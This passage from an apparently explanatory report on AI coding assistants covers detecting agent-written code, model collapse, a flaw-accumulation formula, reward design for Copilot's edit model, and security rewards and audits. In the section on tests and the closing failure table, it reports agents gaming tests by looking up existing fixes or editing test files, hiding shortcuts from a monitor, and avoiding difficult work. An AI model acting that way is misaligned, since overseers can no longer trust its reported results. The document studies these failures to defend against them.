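The rows are hard to compare. The projects in the first row all existed before April 2020, but about 55% of commits on GitHub since June 2026 went to new repositories, so old projects are a poor guide to the rest. The second row leaves out projects with no agent commits, so its share is too high for public code as a whole. The last row apparently includes private repositories. Pull requests and commits also measure different things, because a developer can commit directly without opening a pull request.

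The numbers also go out of date quickly. AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests from 2025, contains 5,137 from Claude Code, while Amplifying's tracker attributes about 1.6 million to it in a single week of October 2026.

### Unsigned work and unreliable detectors

A count of signatures gives a lower bound on how many changes an agent helped with. Horikawa and colleagues explain that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its line off. The default for crediting Copilot in Visual Studio Code changed in three consecutive releases, so a count of signed commits could jump even if Copilot use did not increase.

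Counts of agent-written code also depend on which marks a search looks for. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by searching for Claude Code's own account. When they also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about thirty times as many. Their method almost entirely misses OpenAI's Codex, which opened 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but left recognizable marks on only 843 commits. Many projects squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the agent's credit. Inline suggestions are even harder to count because completion tools leave no explicit traces, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), that paper estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of the 128,018 projects it searched had adopted an agent by February 2026, but a project can adopt an agent and use it for very little of its code.

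A signature can also overstate how much an agent wrote, because a developer may have rewritten most of the change before committing it under shared credit. The lower bound therefore applies to changes that involved an agent, and the share of lines that agents wrote could be higher or lower.

The maintainer of one media player rejected a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, because he thought it was probably AI-generated. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The commits carried no agent's signature, and the contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. A dataset that labels unsigned commits as human-written would have labelled these as human-written without any evidence that the contributor was right.

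Software can't reliably settle such disputes either. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from the commits in their dataset and trained detectors to recognize agents' work. The best detector had an 86% chance of ranking a random agent commit above a random human one, but at most 33% of the commits it flagged had come from agents.

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the commits it flags, because agent commits are a small share of the total. If agents signed 59 of 1,000 commits, a detector that flags 36 of those 59 and 73 of the other 941 has a false alarm rate below 8%, but only 36 of its 109 flags (33%) are correct. Some of the apparent false alarms may be unsigned agent commits, so the true figure could be higher than 33%, but nobody can check this.

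The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. But people who build training sets usually keep the files and drop the messages. The chance of a correct ranking fell to 72% when the detectors used only the code changes. They also did badly on agents that weren't in their training data, and one method ranked Claude Code's commits barely better than chance.

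These results are compatible with the estimate by Daniotti and colleagues, because a detector with known error rates can estimate an average over millions of functions and still be too inaccurate for deciding which files to remove. *AICD Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors of AI-written code, reports that the detectors perform far below the level needed for practical use, especially on unfamiliar kinds of code and on files that people and models wrote together.

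As a rough estimate, assistants probably write a third or more of new public code. They wrote more than a quarter of American developers' Python functions before the rise of agents, and about a third of sampled pull requests in September 2026 carried their marks. Their share of a training set depends on how much of the set is new. If assistants wrote 40% of the recent code, they wrote 8% of a set that is 20% recent, or 32% if the builders prefer modern code and 80% of the set is recent.

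### Replacing old data or adding to it

Researchers disagree about how assistant-written code in the training data affects a model, partly because their experiments make different assumptions about what happens to the old data.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write text, fine-tuned the next model on that text instead of the articles, and repeated the process. Later models produced more and more errors and lost information about unusual subjects, a decline the researchers call model collapse. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

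Rare patterns are the most likely to disappear. Suppose one function in 1,000 includes a precaution against log injection, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 functions for the next training set. The chance that none of them includes the precaution is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn it from. Common patterns are almost certain to survive, so the code becomes more uniform over the generations even if the average function looks no worse.

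*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports experiments on successive models, including language models trained on short stories. Models trained only on their predecessors' output got steadily worse, but models did not collapse when each one's output was added to the existing data instead of replacing it.

They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error after the first. If the data accumulates, generation *i* contributes only 1/*i* of the collection, and its contribution to the squared error is at most 1/*i*² of the first generation's. The total can't exceed

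1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error, however long the process continues. After five generations, replacement gives 5 times the original error and accumulation gives at most 1.46 times.

Old repositories mostly stay online, so public code accumulates, and the second assumption is closer to reality. But old code is becoming a smaller share of the total. Developers and agents made 34.3 billion commits on GitHub in the year to September 2026, according to @IT. *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that 7.4 billion of them came in September alone. A team that trains on a fixed amount of code and prefers recent files will also discard much of the old code, which brings its training data somewhat closer to replacement.

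Another possible remedy is to keep model output out of the data. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) tests this in a similar recursive experiment with ordinary text and reports that it prevented collapse. Doing the same for code would require much better detectors than those Horikawa and colleagues tested.

### Five generations of code models

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran the replacement experiment on four open code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps.

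They compared three arrangements. The first had no filter. The second used a fixed rule, such as accepting a program only if Python could compile it, or only if it was long enough and not too repetitive. In the third, the model scored its own programs and kept the top quarter. This table gives the share of attempts that passed all tests on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval.

| Model | At the start | After 5 rounds, no filter | Best fixed rule | Best self-scoring |
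|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every arrangement, even when a compile check removed broken programs. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs that passed the check ran successfully, compared with 33.4% of the unfiltered ones. The model trained on the programs that passed still lost almost three quarters of its score, because a program can run without solving the problem.

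Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs checks from outside the model, arguing that a model tends to approve its own mistakes. If 60% of a model's programs are correct, a reviewer that accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones gives the next model a training set that is 82% correct (0.54/0.66). If the reviewer accepts 90% of both, the set is 60% correct, the same as with no review. In one of the self-scoring runs, the model's scores for its own programs rose while its benchmark results fell.

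The argument is sound, but the results only partly support the conclusion. Self-scoring gave the best final result for three of the four models on HumanEval+. On MBPP+, a second benchmark, StarCoder2 and Code Llama had better final results with no filter than with either filter in the table. None of the fixed rules checked whether a program did what the task required, so the experiment shows that weak outside checks fail, but not whether good ones would work.

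The experiment is also an extreme case. Each round used only generated code, except for some ordinary text for two of the models. Training a small model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 programs could damage it even if people had written the programs. A parallel run on human-written programs would show how much of the decline comes from the repeated fine-tuning itself.

Song and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how variety might shrink. It represents each program as a point in a space with many dimensions and assumes that each round of retraining stretches some directions more than others. If a round multiplies one direction by 1.1 and another by 0.9, the ratio of the first direction's variance to the second's grows by a factor of (1.1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 7.4, over five rounds. The programs then differ mainly in one respect. The model is an approximation, and real retraining may not follow it.

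The benchmarks measured correctness, so these runs provide no direct evidence about security. Sun and colleagues showed that agents tend to imitate insecure code elsewhere in a project. Retraining on such code could have the same effect more permanently.

### A recursion for flaws

A simple formula shows when flaws should build up. Let *h* be the share of human-written code with a flaw, *a* the share of the training set that assistants wrote, and *f* the flaw rate of the current training set. Some assistant code gets rejected, so let *r* be the flaw rate of the code that survives acceptance and review, relative to the data the model trained on. If *r* is 1.2 and the old data was 10% flawed, the surviving assistant code is 12% flawed. The next training set then has a flaw rate of

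*f*(next) = (1 − *a*)*h* + *a* × *r* × *f*.

If *h* = 10%, *a* = 0.5, *r* = 1.2 and *f* starts at 10%, the first new training set has a flaw rate of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.2 × 10% = 11%.

| Training set | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| First new set | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Second | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| Third | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| Eventually | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The final values come from setting *f*(next) equal to *f*, which gives

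*f* = (1 − *a*)*h* / (1 − *a* × *r*).

The flaw rate stabilizes because people still write half the code, and their flaw rate doesn't depend on the model. The table below shows how much this limits the overall flaw rate.

| Assistants' share of the data | Eventual flaw rate, *r* = 1.2 | Eventual flaw rate, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 32% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
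| 80% | 50% | 5.6% |

At the shares estimated earlier, 8% to 32%, the effect is small in either direction. At a share of 80% it becomes serious, but slowly. With *r* = 1.2, the flaw rate would be about 17% after five generations, still far below the 50% at which it would settle. If *a* × *r* reaches 1, the rate never settles and keeps rising until the formula stops making sense. Song and colleagues' experiment is close to *a* = 1, where there is no human code to keep the rate down.

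Whether flaws accumulate or fade depends on *r*, and *r* depends on what developers accept. Suppose a model trained on data with 10% flaws writes code with 12%. If developers accept 30% of its suggestions whether or not they are flawed, 12% of the accepted code is flawed, and *r* is 1.2. If they accept 30% of the sound suggestions and only 19% of the flawed ones, the flawed share of accepted code is

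0.12 × 0.19 / (0.12 × 0.19 + 0.88 × 0.30) ≈ 8%,

so *r* is 0.8. With the acceptance rates from the order lookup, 40% for insecure suggestions and 30% for safe ones, *r* would be about 1.5.

Review works in the same way, and readers can't tell from the merge rate alone how many flawed changes it removes. By September 2026, developers were merging 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, up from 83% in February, according to @IT. Suppose 12 of every 100 pull requests were flawed and reviewers rejected ten. If they rejected at random, 12% of the merged requests would still be flawed. If all ten rejected requests were flawed, only 2 of the 90 merged ones would be, or about 2%.

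Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For the agent OpenHands, the rate was higher than for humans, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%. The researchers also looked at files in which a person had fixed a bug, and checked who had made the commit just before the fix. Claude Code had made that commit about a third as often as chance would predict from its share of the project's commits.

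This is weak evidence that *r* is below 1 for bugs that people notice. The agents may have worked on easier files, and if developers ask an agent to repair its own bugs, those repairs don't appear among the human fixes. The order lookup wouldn't appear either, because nobody has fixed it.

Visible bugs and hidden flaws may therefore have different values of *r*. Suppose 8% of human code has a visible bug, with *r* = 0.8, and another 2% has a hidden flaw, with *r* = 1.2. At *a* = 0.5, visible bugs settle at 6.7% and hidden flaws at 2.5%. The total falls from 10% to 9.2%, so the code appears to improve even though hidden flaws become 25% more common.

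The formula holds *h* constant, although people learn from assistants' code and may copy its mistakes. It also holds *r* constant, although training on acceptance could raise it by making flaws harder to see, and better models or scanners could lower it. It treats all flaws as equally harmful and ignores variety, so it would miss the loss of a rare precaution. Most importantly, it assumes that a model's flaws come from its public training data. Vendors train models further after that stage, which can weaken or break that link.

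### When training on model output helps

Model developers train on generated code deliberately, often with good results. Qwen2.5-Coder, one of the models that declined sharply in Song and colleagues' experiment, is an example. According to its technical report (Hui and colleagues, 2024), its developers had the previous Qwen code model write training data, kept only the code that ran, and combined it with a large amount of other text and code.

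Gunasekar and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained phi-1, a small model, on carefully selected public code and on textbook passages written by GPT-3.5. They then fine-tuned it on Python exercises and solutions, also written by GPT-3.5, which raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 51%. Training on generated code clearly didn't ruin the model, but the gain probably exaggerates the improvement in ordinary programming because the exercises resembled the short problems in the benchmark.

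GitHub's completion model also benefited from synthetic training examples. When asked to fill a gap in code, chat models often put the new code in the wrong place, repeat what comes before the cursor or overwrite what comes after it. GitHub fine-tuned its model on examples designed to correct these errors, and reports better results than a small OpenAI model on a gap-filling benchmark.

In these cases, the generated data adds information that the model being trained didn't already have, such as a stronger model's knowledge or the result of running the code. Tests can also filter out most of the wrong programs. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 attempts are correct, and the tests accept all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 30 correct and 3.5 wrong programs pass on average, so the share of wrong programs falls from 70% to about 10%, and *r* in the recursion is 0.15.

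The same filter can miss security flaws. If half the generated order lookups are insecure, half of those that pass ordinary tests will be insecure too. A filter lowers *r* only for the faults it checks for, so a vendor can use synthetic data to improve its model's benchmark scores for years while some hidden flaws remain as common as before.

None of these experiments shows that a deployed model has become worse because assistants wrote part of its public training data. Song and colleagues degraded small models under conditions that no vendor would choose for a product. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models had improved, which suggests the opposite, though the improvement could hide a small loss from assistant-written data.

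To isolate that loss, a vendor would have to train two copies of the same model, one with assistant-written code and one without. It can't identify all such code. The simplest substitute is to leave out everything written after 2021, but that would also remove the newer programming interfaces that the model needs to learn. A fairer test would add known assistant-written files to one copy's training data and an equal number of recent human-written files for similar tasks to the other's. GitHub could collect the assistant-written files from Copilot's logs wherever its terms allow, but it would find it harder to confirm that the other files were written without an assistant's help.

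## Building a signal that rewards working code

Acceptance, retention and merges all depend on what people notice, so a team that trains an assistant on usage can't remove hidden flaws by switching to a better single measure. It can combine several measures, add automatic checks for faults people miss, audit a sample of accepted code, and stop a release when the results conflict. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* shows how Microsoft does part of this and where it goes wrong.

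### Several measures and a rule for conflicts

Microsoft tested its new model twice against the two models it was meant to replace. In the first test, it changed only the model. In the second, it also changed the editor, for example by no longer repeating suggestions the developer had ignored. The table gives the change per user with its 95% margin of error.

| Measure | New model alone | New model and new editor behaviour |
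|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.92% ± 7.50 | +4.43% ± 7.41 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% ± 12.20 | −10.06% ± 9.85 |
| Characters retained after 30 seconds | −13.27% ± 7.45 | −3.25% ± 5.67 |
| Characters retained after 5 minutes | −11.56% ± 7.83 | −2.42% ± 6.00 |

Developers kept much less of the code from the model alone and dismissed more of its suggestions, but a team that counted only acceptances would have missed both problems. Microsoft shipped the second combination.

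The evidence for that release is mixed. The losses in retained characters weren't statistically significant. The 10.06% drop in dismissals had a p-value of 0.0453, just below the usual limit of 0.05, but it isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction. That correction divides the limit by 12, the number of measures Microsoft reported, which lowers it to about 0.004. The faster response times pass this stricter test. Microsoft also acknowledges that it tested 24 candidates and took its published results from the same experiments it used to choose the models, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

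A rule that blocks a release only for statistically significant losses is lenient when the experiment is imprecise. In the test behind Microsoft's previous release, the estimated change in dismissals was +16.0%, with an interval from −3% to +35%, which counted as no significant regression. Microsoft says it also delays a release if the results are too uncertain or staff find a serious fault, but it doesn't say how much uncertainty would cause a delay.

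Suppose a team decides in advance to tolerate a loss of at most 5% in retained characters. The interval at five minutes runs from −8.4% to +3.6%, which includes larger losses, so the release would have to wait. If the true change is −2.42%, the margin of error must shrink from 6.00 to 2.58 points to rule out a loss above 5%. That takes (6.00/2.58)², or about 5.4 times as many users. Every candidate would need a longer or larger experiment, and the team still couldn't detect a fault that affects none of the measures.

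### How Microsoft grades an edit

Microsoft's model writes each edit as a patch, which specifies the file and line where the edit applies, the lines to delete, and the lines to add. During reinforcement learning, every response receives a reward of 0 or 1.

Fixed rules mostly decide which responses earn 0. For example, a patch fails if it names a line that doesn't exist or repeats the code that follows it. If the file compiled before the edit, it must compile afterwards. A language model grader then scores the remaining edits from 0 to 1, and an edit needs at least 0.8 to earn the reward. When the reference answer is to leave the code alone, any edit earns 0. When the reference contains an edit and the assistant suggests nothing, the grader decides whether silence was reasonable, using a threshold of 0.5.

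Training at this scale requires a lot of grading. Each training step for Microsoft's first unified model used 64 editing situations with eight attempts at each. The released version came after 2,690 steps, so the team had to grade about 1.4 million responses for that version alone. The team made 173 reinforcement learning runs before it had a model to ship.

Acceptance also affects this reward indirectly. Microsoft calibrated the grader by comparing its verdicts with signals such as developers' acceptances and dismissals, and having an agent rewrite the grader's instructions over 24 rounds. The grader's false negatives fell by 8.4% and its false positives by 1.1%. If Nadia accepted the insecure order lookup and the grader rejected it, this procedure would count the grader's correct verdict as an error. A team can avoid this by having security experts label some of the calibration examples.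 Microsoft mentions no security check among its rules or benchmarks.

Microsoft also tried adding a small bonus for responses with several patches, because it wanted the model to make related edits together. The models did produce slightly more edits (a median of 1.41 per response, versus 1.33 without the bonus), but some were pointless, such as trivial comments. In an offline test, a language model judged 30.7% of edits acceptable with the bonus and 34.4% without it. The test compared only nine candidates in each group, and they differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but Microsoft dropped the bonus.

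### What the benchmarks and experiments missed

Microsoft narrows its candidates in four stages:

1. a quick check on 19 cases based on faults that staff had found
2. four larger benchmarks, including completions that must pass unit tests and replays of situations in which developers had accepted or rejected a suggestion
3. trial use by staff and larger human evaluations
4. A/B tests on randomly chosen users

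The first stage exists because the others missed a fault. Suppose a developer adds a `password` field after `email` in one part of a form, and the model offers to do the same elsewhere. Early versions wrote the right line but put it in the wrong place, such as before `email`. The offline benchmarks and A/B tests both missed this. Internal testing found misplaced insertions, duplicated code and too many suggestions in two candidates that had met all the numerical criteria.

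An A/B test can easily miss such a fault if it is uncommon. If 1% of suggestions are misplaced and developers reject all of them, total acceptances fall by about 1%, but the margin of error for acceptances in Microsoft's Phase 1 test was more than 9%.

To fix the problem, the engineers corrected 355 examples of misplaced insertions, repeated each one five times in the training data and added a separate grader that checked only for this fault. They feared that adding another instruction to the main grader, which already had 14 criteria, would make it worse at applying the others. The released model passed all 19 quick checks, but Microsoft had used those checks to choose it, so the perfect score isn't independent evidence.

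Offline scores were also a poor guide to results with users. Microsoft compared benchmark and A/B results for 20 candidates, and none of the correlations it shows was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Candidates that scored higher on one benchmark of editing scenarios tended to have more dismissals, perhaps because the score partly reflected how often a model made suggestions. The replay benchmark was more promising, since candidates with a better ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections had fewer dismissals in both phases, but each phase had at most ten experiments, so this could be chance.

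A team should use offline tests to exclude models with known faults, not to rank models by small differences in score. It also helps to have experts in each programming language review the output, as GitHub does for its completion models. Trial use and expert review take staff time, and they reveal only the faults that the people involved happen to encounter and recognize.

### Compilers and tests in the reward

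Compiling the code is the easiest check to run. It catches misspelled names and broken syntax in many languages, but a function that does nothing can still compile. Microsoft's version of the check also applies only if the file compiled before the edit. Files often don't compile while a developer is halfway through a statement, which is when many suggestions appear.

Tests check behaviour, but they are slower to run and someone has to write them. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) points out that rewarding a program only when it passes every test teaches the model almost nothing if programs hardly ever pass. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt and makes eight attempts, there is a 92% chance (0.99⁸) that all eight fail and training has no success to reinforce. Partial credit for each test passed solves this, but a model can then get most of the reward from easy tests while failing the important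 one.

An agent can also pass the tests without solving the problem. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team recorded what its agents did while fixing old bugs. Agents looked up an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% overall. The team therefore added a monitor that reads each agent's commands and lowers the reward for suspicious shortcuts.

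| Result on three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, with a suspected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, with no suspected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |

Some of the improvement may not be real, because the team also uses the monitor to identify shortcuts in the results. An agent that learned to hide its shortcuts would appear in the second row. The team tries to prevent this by reviewing new attempts throughout training and adding any tricks it finds to the monitor, so the monitor needs continual maintenance.

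### Adding a security check

A security scanner can lower the reward for insecure code that passes its tests. Suppose developers accept the insecure order lookup 40% of the time and the safe one 30%, as before. The scanner flags 80% of insecure lookups and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and each flag costs *k*. The average rewards are

insecure: 0.40 − 0.80*k*

safe: 0.30 − 0.20*k*

The safe version earns more only if *k* is above 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A worse scanner requires a larger penalty. If it wrongly flagged 60% of safe lookups, *k* would have to be above 0.50. Both versions would then have a negative average reward, so a model that earns 0 for making no suggestion would learn not to suggest lookups.

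Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that many ordinary vulnerability scanners are slow, recognize only certain flaws and need complete code that compiles. They instead trained a language model to detect vulnerabilities. On four benchmarks, it found 81% of the vulnerable code on average, but only 59% of the code it flagged was vulnerable.

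A detector alone would reward an empty file, which contains no vulnerabilities. Their method, SecCoderX, therefore also compares the new code with what the model wrote before training:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity).

The format score is 1 for correctly presented code. The security score is 2 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the code is no more than 50% longer and less than 30% shorter than the original, and −2 if it is much longer or shorter. The similarity score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the code's structure is to the original's.

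Here is how the formula would score the order lookup, assuming the detector is right, the model originally wrote the insecure version, and the safe version's similarity is 0.8.

| New code | Security | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, three lines | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Safe, three lines | 2 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Safe, six lines | 2 | −2 | −6.2 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | −3.0 |

The formula correctly penalizes the empty answer, but it penalizes the safe version shown earlier even more, only because that version spreads the database command over several lines. Three extra lines wouldn't matter in a 100-line file. Before training, a team should test its reward on small examples like these, since the test takes an afternoon and can expose an unintended incentive.

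The method modestly improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising its combined score for security and function from 32.45% to 35.82%. Two earlier training methods lowered the score to about 20%, mainly because the resulting models wrote much less working code. One of the two benchmarks used a language model to judge whether the code worked, so part of this result depends on another grader that can make mistakes.

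Attacking code gives stronger evidence about its security than reading it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) removes the security reward only when an attack produces an observed violation. Writing new attacks at every training step would take a lot of resources, so the researchers prepare a fixed set for each task, based on the untrained model's solutions. A model could learn to resist those attacks while keeping flaws they don't cover. To check for this, the researchers evaluate the model on 164 separate tasks, using tests that are not used in the reward. Training this way also requires many tasks with security tests, and *AuraForge* (2026) builds such tests automatically for 679 tasks.

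SecCoderX and the attack-based method both train on predefined tasks, so they don't show how well a security reward would work in a product that also rewards acceptance.

### How many suggestions to audit

Even a good set of checks leaves some flaws undetected, so the team needs people to examine code that users accepted. To estimate a flaw rate near 10% to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, it needs

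*n* = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 860 accepted suggestions.

At ten minutes each, that is about 143 hours of expert work. The formula also assumes that the suggestions are independent. If many come from the same few developers, who tend to accept the same kinds of mistake, the team needs more suggestions.

The sample must be random because a convenient one can give a badly wrong flaw rate. Suppose developers accept 10,000 suggestions, of which 1,000 (10%) are flawed. They later edit 2,000 of the 10,000, including 600 flawed ones. An auditor who checks only edited code finds a flaw rate of 30%, and one who checks only untouched code finds 5%. A larger sample of either kind would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. The team can include extra database or login code, provided it gives those suggestions less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

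Auditing accepted code alone can't show whether developers' choices favour flaws. If developers accept 30 of every 100 suggestions and three of those 30 are flawed, the effect on training depends on how many of the other 70 are flawed.

| Flaw rate among rejected suggestions | Acceptance rate for flawed code | Acceptance rate for sound code |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
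| 4% | 52% | 29% |

Rewarding acceptance would discourage flaws in the first row and encourage them in the third, but an audit of accepted code would give the same result for all three rows. We can distinguish them by also auditing a random sample of rejected suggestions.

Auditors miss flaws too. If they catch 70% of them, a true flaw rate of 10% will look like 7%. The team can estimate the share that auditors miss by planting known flaws in the sample. The auditors also shouldn't know which model wrote the code or whether the developer accepted it. The team can audit only code that it has permission to read, so its results may not apply to customers who withhold theirs.

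### Using outcomes that arrive months later

Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. They plan to adapt its training to longer tasks, where reactions will be rarer but will concern a finished result. Reverts may take weeks to appear, and security incidents years.

Incidents are too rare to use directly as rewards. If one accepted suggestion in 50,000 causes an incident, a million acceptances produce only 20. Incidents are more useful as a source of checks. When someone finally discovers the hole in Nadia's order lookup, the vendor can write a test for it, search its logs for similar suggestions and correct their rewards. It can then run the test on every later model. Searching the logs requires keeping old suggestions for a long time, which takes storage and may conflict with the vendor's privacy promises.

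Reverts are more common but, like other later changes, they don't always mean the code was faulty. A vendor should give a suggestion a negative reward only if the explanation for the revert identifies a fault in that code. If nobody has reverted a suggestion, the vendor should conclude only that no problem has been found so far.

### Giving less weight to quota-driven use

Acceptances made to satisfy an employer's quota should count for less. In the earlier example, developers accepted 6% of bad suggestions normally and 26% under a quota. If each group supplied half the data, the average would be 16%. Giving the quota group a quarter of the normal weight reduces it to

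(6% + 0.25 × 26%) / 1.25 = 10%.

The vendor first has to find out which developers have a quota. It can ask employers, or look for developers whose acceptances stop at a round number or come faster than anyone could read the code. Both methods will miss some cases. The weighting also reduces the influence of sceptical developers who use the assistant only because they have to.

How much to reduce the weight of doubtful data needs testing. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a model on engineers' sessions and varied the weight of the parts that had drawn a negative reaction. With those parts at full weight, the model averaged 41.8% on three benchmarks. A weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving those parts out gave 37.2%. The sessions did not involve quotas, but the results show that discarding doubtful data can make a model worse.

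### Recording which code an assistant wrote

To connect a revert or an incident with a suggestion, the vendor has to know where the code came from. The editor should record the origin when it inserts the code, because guessing afterwards is unreliable, as the studies of unsigned commits showed. A useful label contains the model's version, an identifier for the suggestion, the lines it covers and whether the developer has changed them.

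The label needs at least four values: assistant-written, assistant-written and then edited, typed by hand, and unknown. Without "unknown", old code and text pasted from a chat window would count as human work. The labels should go into the project's history with each commit, so they remain after the editor's logs expire. People who build later training sets could then scan assistant-written code more strictly or limit its share.

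Reformatting a file, moving a function or combining several commits can separate a label from its code, and developers may remove labels they find embarrassing. Employers might also use labels to set targets for AI-written code. The vendor can reduce this risk by not giving managers figures for individual developers.

### Failures, signs and remedies

| Failure | Sign that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
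| The model offers easy fragments | Acceptances rise while retained characters fall | Reward complete pieces of code and charge for each interruption |
| The model adds comments or needless edits | Suggestions grow, but no more of them pass tests | Remove the bonus for size and penalize padding |
| Visible mistakes become hidden flaws | Acceptance rises, and so does the flaw rate in random audits | Add a check for those flaws and correct the rewards |
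| The model learns to satisfy one scanner | That scanner finds fewer flaws, but separate attacks still succeed | Keep some security tests out of training and replace them regularly |
| An agent finds the answer or changes the tests | Its commands show searches for the fix or edits to test files | Block access, monitor attempts and count shortcuts as failures |
| The model avoids difficult work | The success rate rises while the number of completed tasks falls | Count broken and abandoned attempts, as Cursor now does with invalid tool calls |
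| A rare fault reaches users | Staff report the same mistake while A/B results look normal | Add the fault to a fixed set of cases that every candidate must pass |
| A release passes by luck | One measure out of many improves, and a repeat test finds no gain | Correct for the number of tests and repeat the experiment |
| A quota inflates acceptance | Acceptances cluster at a target or come too fast to read | Give that data less weight and test the effect |
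| A flaw returns through public code | A new model repeats a flaw found in code labelled as assistant-written | Scan labelled code before training on it |
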